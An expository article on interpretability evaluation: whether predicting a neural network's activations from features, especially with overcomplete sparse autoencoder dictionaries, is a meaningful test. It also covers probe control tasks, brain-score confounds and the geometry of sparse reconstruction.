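# Overcomplete dictionaries and whether predicting a network's activations is a real test of its features

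## Predicting activations from features, and what makes a test trivial

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. At each layer, a network such as a language model computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for the input or for each word of the input. The vector's length, $d$, is 768 in several commonly studied small models and many thousands in large ones. The numbers have no labels. A *feature* is something the network is claimed to represent, either a property of the input, such as grammatical number or the identity of a speaker, or a direction in the space of activations.

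Researchers test such proposals by predicting features from activations or activations from features. In a decoding test, or *probe*, they train a small model to predict a property, say singular or plural, from the activation, and count how often it is right. In an *encoding test*, they predict the whole activation vector from the properties of the input. The names come from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, draw the same contrast for brain recordings. A linear encoding model predicts measured responses as a weighted sum of stimulus properties, and a linear decoding model predicts stimulus properties as a weighted sum of responses.

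A toy case shows how differently the two can turn out. Suppose a network represents each of four words with three numbers, and someone proposes two features: whether the word names an animal and whether it is plural.

| Word | Animal | Plural | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| chairs | 0 | 1 | (0, 2, −1) |
| dog | 1 | 0 | (4, 0, −1) |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | (4, 2, 1) |

The first number is 4 for animals and 0 otherwise, and the second is 2 for plurals and 0 otherwise. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, therefore gets both features right on every word. The encoding test involves predicting all three numbers from the features. The best linear prediction is 4 × animal for the first number and 2 × plural for the second. For the third it is 0, because that number depends on the combination of the two features and neither predicts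 it alone.

### Explained variance

The usual score for an encoding test is *explained variance*:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the prediction of it, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and a score of 0 means that the features predict no better than using the average every time. The score can fall below 0 on data that was not used for fitting. One reason to test on such data is that a model with many weights can fit its training examples well and still fail to predict new ones.

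In the toy case, the four activations lie at a mean squared distance of 6 from their average, (2, 1, 0). The prediction from both features is wrong only in the third number, with a squared error of 1 on each word, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The animal feature alone scores 0.67 and the plural feature alone 0.17. A probe would have scored 100% on both features, without showing that the animal feature explains four times as much of the variance as the plural feature, or that the two together leave some of it unexplained.

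The same thing happens in real networks. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show which property matters more to the activations, because the two classification problems have different numbers of classes, and because high accuracy shows that the information is available but doesn't measure how much it shapes the vector. Explained variance puts every feature on the same scale.

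### Features fixed in advance, and features learned from the activations

Two quite different procedures count as encoding tests, and much of the argument over whether such tests mean anything depends on which one people are discussing.

In a *fixed-feature test*, researchers choose the features from a hypothesis before looking at the activations, then fit only the linear weights. Shen and colleagues do this by describing each moment of speech by its acoustics, its speech sounds, the speaker, the grammar of the current word and a standard vector for that word's meaning. They predict the activation from all of these using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and score the predictions on a held-out fifth of the data. To measure one group of features, they delete it, fit again, and see how much the unexplained variance rises. If grammar adds nothing once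 the identity of the word is in the regression, deleting it will hardly change the error, however well a probe can read grammar from the same activations.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, ran a fixed-feature test in which the correct features were known. They trained a small transformer on artificial sentences generated by a tree of hidden variables, then used ordinary least squares to predict its activations from the tree's 63 nodes. Each node has 32 possible values, and each value has its own 0-or-1 indicator, which makes 2,016 indicators, all determined by the sentence and its tree. The activations do encode some of these features. At the embedding layer, an activation encodes only its own token (a word in this artificial language), but one layer later, the activation at the second position encodes the parent variable that generated the first two tokens.

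The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third example, which doesn't use regression. Makelov and colleagues built a set of directions for GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences where the right next word is one of two names. Earlier research had identified which attributes of these sentences the model uses. The direction for each value of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. The predicted activation for a sentence is the overall average plus the directions for that sentence's attribute values.

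In a *learned-dictionary test* nobody writes the list of features down first. A training procedure finds the features, and it finds them in the activations themselves. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that takes in an activation and tries to output the same activation again, by way of a wide middle layer in which few units are active:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

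The first equation is the SAE's encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ is a list of $n$ numbers called the *latents*. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector of length $d$ called an *atom*, and the $n$ atoms form the *dictionary*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the latents as the weights in a sum of atoms. Adding a constant to that sum gives the rebuilt activation. A dictionary is *overcomplete* when it has more atoms than the activation has numbers ($n > d$). Researchers usually choose $n$ to be a multiple of $d$.

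Training adjusts both matrices to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error that also appears in explained variance. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Ideally, researchers would limit the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is $L_0$. But almost every small change to the weights leaves that number unchanged, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sum of sizes is used instead. It also explains that training usually holds every atom at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could halve all its latents and double all its atoms, which would halve the penalty without changing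 the output or increasing sparsity.

As a side effect, the penalty pushes the latents that should be active below their proper values. Several later designs avoid this by controlling the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold.

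These dictionaries can score extremely well. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE with 8,192 latents reconstructed an image model's 768-dimensional activations with an explained variance of 0.9978 on images outside the training set. A list of hand-written features is unlikely to explain nearly as much of the variance.

"Encoding" means opposite things for SAEs and in neuroscience. An encoding test predicts activations from features, which in an SAE is the job of the *decoder*. The SAE's encoder maps activations to features, as a probe does. Engineers took the names from signal compression, where a signal is first encoded and then decoded, whereas neuroscientists treated the outside world as the thing encoded and the brain's response as the code. Shi and colleagues face the same conflict in their theoretical work and call the SAE's encoder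 a decoder, because it recovers feature values from an activation. It is safest to identify each map by its input and output rather than its name.

An SAE therefore maps activations to features as well as features to activations, unlike the fixed-feature test. When Shen and colleagues predict the activation for a new moment of speech, they take the feature values from the recording and its annotations. When an SAE "predicts" a new activation, its encoder has computed the latents from that same activation. Testing on held-out data can still detect a dictionary that fits only its training set, but the latents still come from the activations being predicted.

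If the penalty is light, an SAE with four latents, one more than the number of dimensions in the activation, can rebuild the activations for all four toy words almost perfectly with a single latent active on each word. One atom points along the activation for *dog*, another along the activation for *dogs*, and so on. The score is close to 1, compared with 0.83 for the two sensible features, but none of the four latents stands for "animal" or "plural".

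### Why an unrestricted probe always succeeds

The suspicion that a good score may mean nothing first arose over probes, where the argument is clearest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that when a representation loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn to predict anything from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a theorem.

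They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the activations that a model such as BERT computes from it, and $T$ a property such as the part of speech of a word. They assume only that no two words in context ever have exactly the same activation. This assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible activation vectors (the theorem ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic). Activations are computed from the sentence, and processing cannot add information, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences share their activations, one can in principle compute the sentence from the activations, so by the same argument $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$, and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe therefore measures how much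 information a sentence contains about its own grammar, which is a fact about language, and the result would be the same for any model that gives different inputs different activations.

The model doesn't need to be trained. Pimentel and colleagues note that vectors drawn at random for each sentence would also all be different, with probability 1, so a table of random numbers satisfies the assumption as well as BERT does. Real probes are far from perfect, and a lookup table for every possible sentence is infeasible. The theorem describes the limit that probes approach as they grow stronger, but not how quickly they approach it. Pimentel and colleagues think researchers should study that speed instead, which they call "ease of extraction", but they offer no measure of it.

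Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a practical remedy, the *control task*. In a control for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "love" might be a preposition in every sentence. The model can't have learned these random labels in training, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

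They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on real tags, at 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, and a probe can tag many words correctly from their identity alone.

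Pimentel and colleagues object to this remedy because they think memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a measure shouldn't reward probes for doing it badly. They argue that the strongest probe available gives the best estimate of mutual information. Their own control keeps the labels and degrades the representation by replacing each contextual activation with a fixed vector for the word. Multilingual BERT beat that baseline on part-of-speech tagging in only five of eleven languages, and it added at most 12% on grammatical relations between words. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and comes from training probes on finite data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, provided the control is random.

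Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the random labels but measured the probe's size as well as its errors, by counting the bits needed to transmit both. One probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the random tags required more than five times as many bits (470 kilobits, compared with 85). All of these researchers agree that high accuracy from a probe of unlimited power is no evidence about the network.

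Causal abstraction has the same weakness. This method tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by swapping parts of its activations between inputs and checking that the output changes as the algorithm requires. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables may be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. It also reported perfect scores on randomly initialised language models. Restricting the map to linear functions does not eliminate the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found spurious matches with linear maps too, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

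### Two senses of "trivial"

A test is trivial if its result was never in doubt, which can happen in two ways. The network might pass whatever its activations were, in which case an untrained network or a table of random vectors would have done as well, and passing is no evidence about the network. Or a proposal might pass whatever features it named, in which case passing is no evidence for those features over any others. The unrestricted probe is trivial in both senses, because it would succeed for any property of the input and with any set of vectors that keeps the inputs distinct. Replacing the network with a random one exposes the first kind of triviality, and replacing the features with random ones, as Hewitt and Liang did with their labels, exposes the second.

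A perfect score on an encoding test can be evidence about the network without being evidence for the dictionary's particular atoms. Suppose a network's three-number activations all lie in one plane, and a dictionary of two atoms rebuilds them exactly. This is a real discovery about the network, because most sets of three-number vectors do not lie in a plane. But it does not support those two atoms over others, because any two non-parallel directions in the plane would rebuild the activations equally well. If the dictionary instead has three atoms that do not share a plane, it can rebuild every three-number vector, so a perfect score is no longer evidence about the network either. A badly chosen dictionary, with all three atoms in one plane, could still fail.

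Neither example limited how many atoms could be active at once. An SAE's sparsity penalty does, but its dictionary can have any number of atoms. Whether the limit still restricts which activations a very large dictionary can predict depends on the geometry of high-dimensional space.

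## The case that a large enough feature set explains any activations

The most sceptical view is that a researcher who may add features freely, or choose any map from features to activations, can always reach an explained variance of 1, so a perfect score is no evidence about the network. Four constructions support this view. Each works for any network, trained or random, and relies on a freedom that stricter rules could remove.

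### Features that identify the input

A network with fixed weights always computes the same activation for the same input. If no two inputs have the same list of feature values, that list determines the input and therefore the activation, so some function of the features predicts every activation exactly. Let $f(s)$ be the activation for input $s$ and $\phi(s)$ its list of feature values. The function is then $g = f \circ \phi^{-1}$, which recovers the input from the feature values and applies the network to it.

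The four toy words have different lengths: *dog* has three letters, *dogs* four, *chair* five and *chairs* six. A lookup table from length to activation therefore predicts all four activations exactly. It scores 1, which is higher than the animal and plural features scored with a linear map.

This argument mirrors the one against unrestricted probes, which required the network to give every input a different activation. Here the features, which the researcher chooses, must differ for every input, and the activations can be anything. The unrestricted encoding test is, if anything, worse than the unrestricted probing test, because even a network that gives many inputs the same activation would pass it.

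Requiring a linear map rules out this construction. The best linear prediction from word length explains 0.57 of the variance in the toy activations, nearly all of it because the animal words happen to be shorter. Neuroscientists restrict their maps for the same reason. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) give the example of comparing an early and a late layer of an image network as predictors of activity in visual cortex. A powerful enough map could compute the late layer's features from the early layer's, and the two layers would then score the same. They add that if accurate prediction is the only goal, the features might as well be raw pixels.

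Testing on new data rules out some uninformative explanations but not others. It catches the lookup table, which would predict the activation for *chair* when given *horse* because both words have five letters. But if the "features" are the text itself and the map is a copy of the network, the predictions are exact on every new sentence without showing anything about what the network represents.

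### As many features as inputs

A linear map can also fit any activations if it has enough features. For example, three of the toy words could each have three features decided by coin flips.

| Word | Coin flips | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 1, 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| chairs | 1, 1, 0 | (0, 2, −1) |
| dog | 0, 1, 1 | (4, 0, −1) |

Linear regression predicts the first number of each activation exactly if its weights satisfy $w_1 + w_3 = 0$, $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and $w_2 + w_3 = 4$, which gives −2, 2, 2. The weights 1, 1, −1 fit the second number and 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 fit the third, so the explained variance is 1. Any three other activations would get the same score with different weights. In general, if $N$ inputs have $N$ linearly independent features, the table of feature values is an invertible matrix $F$, and the weights $F^{-1}X$ reproduce any table of activations $X$.

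Even a smaller set of random features explains some of the variance in the data used for fitting. When a regression includes a constant term, the average share is $k/(N-1)$ for $k$ features and $N$ sentences, so 121 random features would explain half the variance across 243 sentences. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, found a similar ratio for a different measure, which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same sentences. Brain scans compared with a shuffled copy of themselves scored about $k/N$, where $k$ here is the number of independent dimensions in the scans.

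The coin-flip features fail when tested on new data. If the flips for *dogs* come out 1, 0, 0, the fitted weights predict (−2, 1, 0.5), while the true activation is (4, 2, 1). The squared error is 37.25. Guessing the average activation of the three training words would have given an error of 10.67. Keeping the number of features well below the number of inputs also prevents the exact fit.

### Two latents for each coordinate

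Some constructions succeed on new data as well. Give a sparse autoencoder two latents for each number in the activation, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. For *dog*, with activation (4, 0, −1), the positive parts are 4, 0, 0 and the negative parts are 0, 0, 1. The decoder adds 4 × (1, 0, 0) and 1 × (0, 0, −1), which gives back the activation exactly. The encoder needs only the ReLU, because for any number $x$,

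$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

A dictionary made up of the coordinate axes and their opposites is the same for every network of a given width. It can reconstruct any vector of that width, including activations from a network nobody has trained yet.

A limit on dictionary size hardly helps. For activations of length 768, the construction uses 1,536 latents, fewer than the 8,192 in the aircraft autoencoder. If the activations never fall below some value $-c$, 768 latents are enough. The encoder adds $c$ to every coordinate so that the ReLU changes nothing, and the decoder subtracts it. To rule out this construction, the limit would have to be smaller than the activation length $d$, and the dictionary would then no longer be overcomplete.

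A limit on $L_0$, the number of active latents, rules out this construction, which needs one active latent for every non-zero coordinate. A typical 768-dimensional activation would need 768 active latents, so an autoencoder's explained variance means little without its $L_0$.

### One atom for each data point

Now suppose only one latent can be active at a time. The four-latent autoencoder for the toy words came close to zero error this way, and a dictionary that contains every activation in a data set reaches zero error, however large the data set is. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, mention the extreme case, a dictionary of all possible signals, as a trivial example.

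In a fixed-feature test, the same thing happens when each input has its own 0-or-1 indicator. Linear regression sets each indicator's weights equal to that input's activation vector, so the fitted weights copy the data. An autoencoder with a ReLU encoder has slightly less freedom because it can pick out a data point only if a flat boundary separates that point from all the others. Such a boundary always exists when the activation vectors all have the same length.

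The copy fails on new data. Suppose *benches* has the activation (0, 2, 3). The best single atom is the one for *chair*, (0, 0, 1), which the decoder can scale to (0, 0, 3), leaving a squared error of 4 out of a total squared length of 13. A large enough dictionary could in principle avoid such errors, but the number of atoms required grows exponentially with the dimension. Limiting the dictionary to fewer atoms than data points also rules out the exact copy. Counting the dictionary's size against it would too, since the copy takes as much space as the activations it explains.

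### What each restriction stops

| Construction | Linear map from features | New data | Limit on $L_0$ | Limit on dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that identify the input | Stops it | Stops it unless the map reruns the network | No effect | No effect |
| As many features as inputs | No effect | Stops it | No effect if each input has its own indicator | Stops it |
| Two latents for each coordinate | No effect | No effect | Stops it | No effect unless $n < d$ |
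| One atom for each data point | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |

No single restriction in the table rules out all four ways of guaranteeing a perfect score. Requiring a linear map, testing on new data and limiting $L_0$ together rule them out, and a careful evaluation of a sparse autoencoder does all three. The sceptic can still object that the score may be inflated. The best evidence on how large the inflation can be comes from neuroscience.

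### Simple predictors of brain responses

In encoding tests, neuroscientists who study language use a language model's activations as features to predict brain responses. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models this way on three data sets. The best, GPT2-XL, accounted for all of the explainable variance (the variance that isn't noise) in one data set. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain, like GPT2-XL, is built to predict upcoming words, and that the transformer architecture may itself make a model's computations more brain-like.

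A group at UCLA re-analysed the same recordings in a 2024 preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues), and at greater length in a 2026 journal article, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues). In the main data set, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner across two experiments, one with 384 sentences and the other with 243. In the second data set, electrodes recorded five people's responses to 416 words. In the third data set, five people listened to eight stories, which produced 1,317 scans.

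A layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 values, and none of these data sets has that many responses. Ordinary least squares can therefore fit the training data exactly, as Hadidi and colleagues note, so the result depends on how the researchers choose the test data. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences before splitting them, which put some sentences of a passage in the training set and others in the test set. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

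To measure the effect, the UCLA group built a feature set with no language in it. They gave each sentence its own indicator, then blurred the indicators so that neighbours in a passage overlapped. For two passages of two sentences each, the features might be:

| Sentence | Features |
|---|---|
| Passage A, first | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Passage A, second | 0.5, 1, 0, 0 |
| Passage B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0.5 |
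| Passage B, second | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 |

This is the construction with as many features as inputs, except that each feature also responds somewhat to related inputs. If the regression trains on the first sentence of passage A, its prediction for the second sentence will resemble the network's response to the first. If all of passage B is in the test set, the last two features are zero throughout training, so the regression can predict nothing about B beyond the average.

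With shuffled splits, the blurred indicators predicted brain responses as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three data sets. Hadidi and colleagues then put both feature sets into one regression to see how much GPT2-XL added. The indicators accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the story data. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the indicators necessarily scored 0, while GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above 0. The GPT2-XL layers that best predicted the passage data also changed, from the early and late layers to the middle ones.

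Part of the indicators' success may come from language, since sentences from the same passage also resemble each other in meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the two causes cannot be separated in these data sets.

Holding out whole passages stops the indicators from predicting the held-out data, but features that recur in every passage can still predict it. Feghhi and colleagues tested two such features on the passage data, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, which together take five numbers. These accounted for 98.4% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL in one experiment and 100% in the other. The nonlinear function in the network's first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. When the researchers add up the vectors for all the words in a sentence, the total therefore grows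 with the sentence's length. The network also adds a vector for each position in the text, and even when those vectors are random, sentences at the same position get similar ones.

The trained model did better in the larger experiment, where it explained 3.15% of the variance in the brain responses. Length and position explained 1.34%, and adding static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, raised this to 2.48%. In the smaller experiment, these simple features explained 3.95% and the trained model explained 3.71%. After choosing the best combination for each point in the brain, Feghhi and colleagues attributed 81% and 90% of GPT2-XL's explained variance in the two experiments to the simple features.

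Hadidi and colleagues extended this to all three data sets. Position and the number of words accounted for over 98% of the untrained model's explained variance in each data set. For the trained model, simple predictors accounted for over 80% in all three, and adding GPT2-XL to them significantly improved prediction at only 3.4% of points in the passage data and 4.7% of the electrodes. The percentage for the story data deserves little weight because its denominator, the variance GPT2-XL explains there, is almost zero.

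None of this required choosing features to match the brain. GPT2-XL's activations encode length and position, among other things, and a linear regression will use any information that helps it predict. The same could happen when predicting a network's activations, but overfitting is much easier to avoid there because activations have no measurement noise and researchers can collect millions of them.

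### Replies in defence of brain scores

Reviewing an earlier version of the critique in *Open reviews*, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025) agreed that shuffled splits are a mistake and that they undermine central results of the 2021 study. But he objected to generalising from that study. He argued that the three data sets are small and odd, with isolated sentences and short passages, while other groups use hours of natural stories. Most of the studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of data, and many since 2016 had included word rate and similar confounds in the regression. The link between predicting words and predicting brain activity has also appeared in much larger samples, including one with fMRI recordings of 100 people.

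Hadidi and colleagues largely accept this in the published article. Of the 28 studies on other data sets that they reviewed, only one had shuffled its splits, and they limit their conclusions to the three data sets. They also concede points that favour the language models. With so few recordings, and such noisy ones, a regression on 1,600 features may overfit where one on five features does not, which would exaggerate the share credited to the simple predictors. Word position may also stand in for something linguistic, because activity in the electrode data rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, and a feature that only counts words will track that too.

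In another defence, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reduced the dimensionality of the data and still found the correlations between models and brains, so the number of features alone cannot explain them. This does not rebut the finding about length and position, which need only five features.

Schrimpf has since tightened the tests himself. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), on which he is a senior author, proposed that a score should drop when the model reads random words and hold up on topics absent from the training data. Linear regression met the first condition. Holding out whole topics halved the trained models' scores, and untrained models still scored about half as high as the trained ones on those topics. With the same number of features, 128, taken from every model, a model's size no longer reliably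 predicted its score.

They attribute the untrained transformer's score to how it combines information across words. Scores were highest with attention and positional encoding together. A sceptic can point out that positional encoding also supplies the position signal that Hadidi and colleagues found sufficient. The two groups agree that models with random weights can score well, but disagree on whether this is a discovery about the brain.

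Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a stricter standard, requiring a model's features to beat the best of several controls, including an equal number of random features and the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 414 comparisons passed, though they relied on few independent recordings. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports the scores more than the usual interpretation of them. Transformer activations predicted brain responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but measures of word prediction and of compression did not reproduce the pattern of scores across layers.

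Varying only the training is the cleanest way to separate what training adds from what a large feature set provides without it. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five on simple English stories and twenty on program code in four forms, and compared them with three copies with random weights. Parra used the same regression for all 28 copies, each of which has 768 features per layer. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual responses, averaged over layers.

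| Brain data | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 single sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Copies trained on English scored clearly higher than copies trained on code on the first two data sets, with no detectable difference on the others. On those two, every English-trained copy also scored higher than every random one, but with only three random copies, the gain over random weights was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Code-trained copies scored about the same as random ones. Parra recommends reporting each score as a gain over an untrained network of the same design. For the single sentences, the score of 0.325 becomes a gain of 0.051.

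## The case that sparsity keeps explained variance meaningful

A dictionary made of the coordinate axes can rebuild any activation, but it has to use about as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Researchers who defend explained variance argue that rebuilding activations from only a few latents is hard unless the activations have a structure that the dictionary matches, so high explained variance at a low $L_0$ is evidence about the network.

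Researchers in signal processing relied on the same idea long before anyone applied it to language models. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, studied denoising a signal by replacing it with its best approximation from a few atoms. This works when the dictionary represents the signal well and noise poorly. They also illustrate how it can fail. Suppose activations are points in a plane and only one atom may be active, so each atom can reach only the points on one line through the origin. Most of the plane is far from any line when there are three atoms, but every direction is close to some line when there are a hundred. Whether sparsity keeps explained variance meaningful therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on $L_0$.

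### The sparsity-fidelity frontier

Any sparse reconstruction has a dictionary size $n$, a number of active atoms $L_0$, and an error. For a given $n$, the *sparsity-fidelity frontier* is the best reconstruction reachable at each $L_0$. An SAE that explains 0.9 of the variance with 200 active latents may be no better than one that explains 0.8 with 20, since both could lie on the same frontier. To show that one training method beats another, researchers compare their errors at the same $n$ and $L_0$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison with 32,768 latents and found that TopK SAEs had a better frontier than ReLU ones.

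They warn against comparing errors across different values of $n$, because a larger dictionary offers more sets of atoms, which makes a low error easier to reach. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent would reconstruct everything perfectly but would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### The rise in the model's loss

Explained variance depends only on the size of the error. Researchers use a second measure of fidelity to test whether the error affects the network's output. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the later layers on those reconstructions, and record how much the model's loss rises. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

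The two measures can differ because squared error counts every direction equally, while the later layers use some directions more than others. In the toy case, the animal and plural features explained 0.83 of the variance while always predicting 0 for the third number. If the later layers used only the third number, that prediction would remove all the information they needed. A prediction that got the third number right and used the average for the other two would explain only 0.17 of the variance but leave the output unchanged. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) put this in terms of derivatives in *The Geometric Wall*. The effect of a small error depends on how fast the output changes in the direction of that error, and in some directions the output may not change at all.

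The SAEs trained on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba, show such a gap. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, doubling $L_0$ from 80 to 160 had a limited effect on explained variance but generally brought the model's loss closer to normal. Explained variance stayed high through almost the whole network, but SAEs on the main stream of activations restored the model's performance much less at layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers.

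At a fixed $L_0$, squared error and the rise in loss can also agree closely. When Gao and colleagues varied only the number of latents, the rise in loss followed a power law in the squared error. The relationship broke down when they changed $k$ on an already trained SAE.

How researchers scale the loss greatly affects how good a reconstruction looks. Many report the share of loss recovered, using the loss with the activations set to zero as the 0% baseline. By that measure, the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activations ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions, which was 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

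Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee (2024) found that these errors raised the loss more than random errors of the same length and called them "pathological". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the difference disappeared in two later studies, which compared SAE errors with errors pointing from one real activation towards another. This is probably because a random direction mostly runs through parts of the space where activations rarely occur and which later layers ignore. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity and the model's loss separately, along with a measure of whether latents distinguish meanings.

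### Why a few atoms can't reach most vectors

The main argument for sparsity is geometric. The weighted sums of $k$ atoms form a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, such as a line for one atom or a plane for two. A dictionary of $n$ atoms contains $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ atoms, each with its own subspace, and it can reconstruct an activation well if the activation is close to any one of these subspaces.

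An explained variance of 0.8 leaves a squared error of 0.2, so the error is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.447, times as long as the centred activation. In three dimensions, only 10.6% of unit vectors are within 0.447 of a given line. Nine atoms used one at a time therefore can't cover every direction, however they are arranged.

In high dimensions each subspace covers far less. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions. Projecting a random vector of that size onto a 20-dimensional subspace preserves on average 20/2,304, or 0.9%, of its squared length, and much larger fractions are extremely rare. *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2018) uses a formula that puts an upper bound on how often they occur. By this formula, fewer than one direction in $10^{774}$ is close enough to a given 20-dimensional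 subspace for an explained variance of 0.8. A dictionary of 73,728 atoms, 32 times the number of dimensions, has about $10^{79}$ sets of 20. Even if their subspaces never overlapped, together they would cover less than one direction in $10^{695}$.

Allowing more active atoms brings more directions within reach, because there are more sets to choose from and each covers more. With 160 active atoms there are about $10^{494}$ sets, each covering less than one direction in $10^{630}$, so nearly all directions are still out of reach. With 320 there are about $10^{893}$ sets, each covering at most one direction in $10^{507}$. That limit would allow the sets together to cover every direction many times over, so this argument no longer excludes any.

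Mulayoff and Michaeli used this kind of counting to find out how large a *universal dictionary* must be, meaning one that approximates every possible vector with $k$ atoms to within a relative error $\varepsilon$. The required size is roughly

$$\frac{n}{d} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/k \,-\, 1}$$

Building such a dictionary shows where the exponent comes from. We can cut the vector into $k$ blocks of $d/k$ numbers, give each block its own small dictionary, and use one atom per block. Each small dictionary needs an atom near every direction in its $d/k$ dimensions, and each extra dimension multiplies the number of atoms needed by about $1/\varepsilon$. A dictionary that doesn't use blocks could be smaller, but by the counting argument its size would still grow exponentially.

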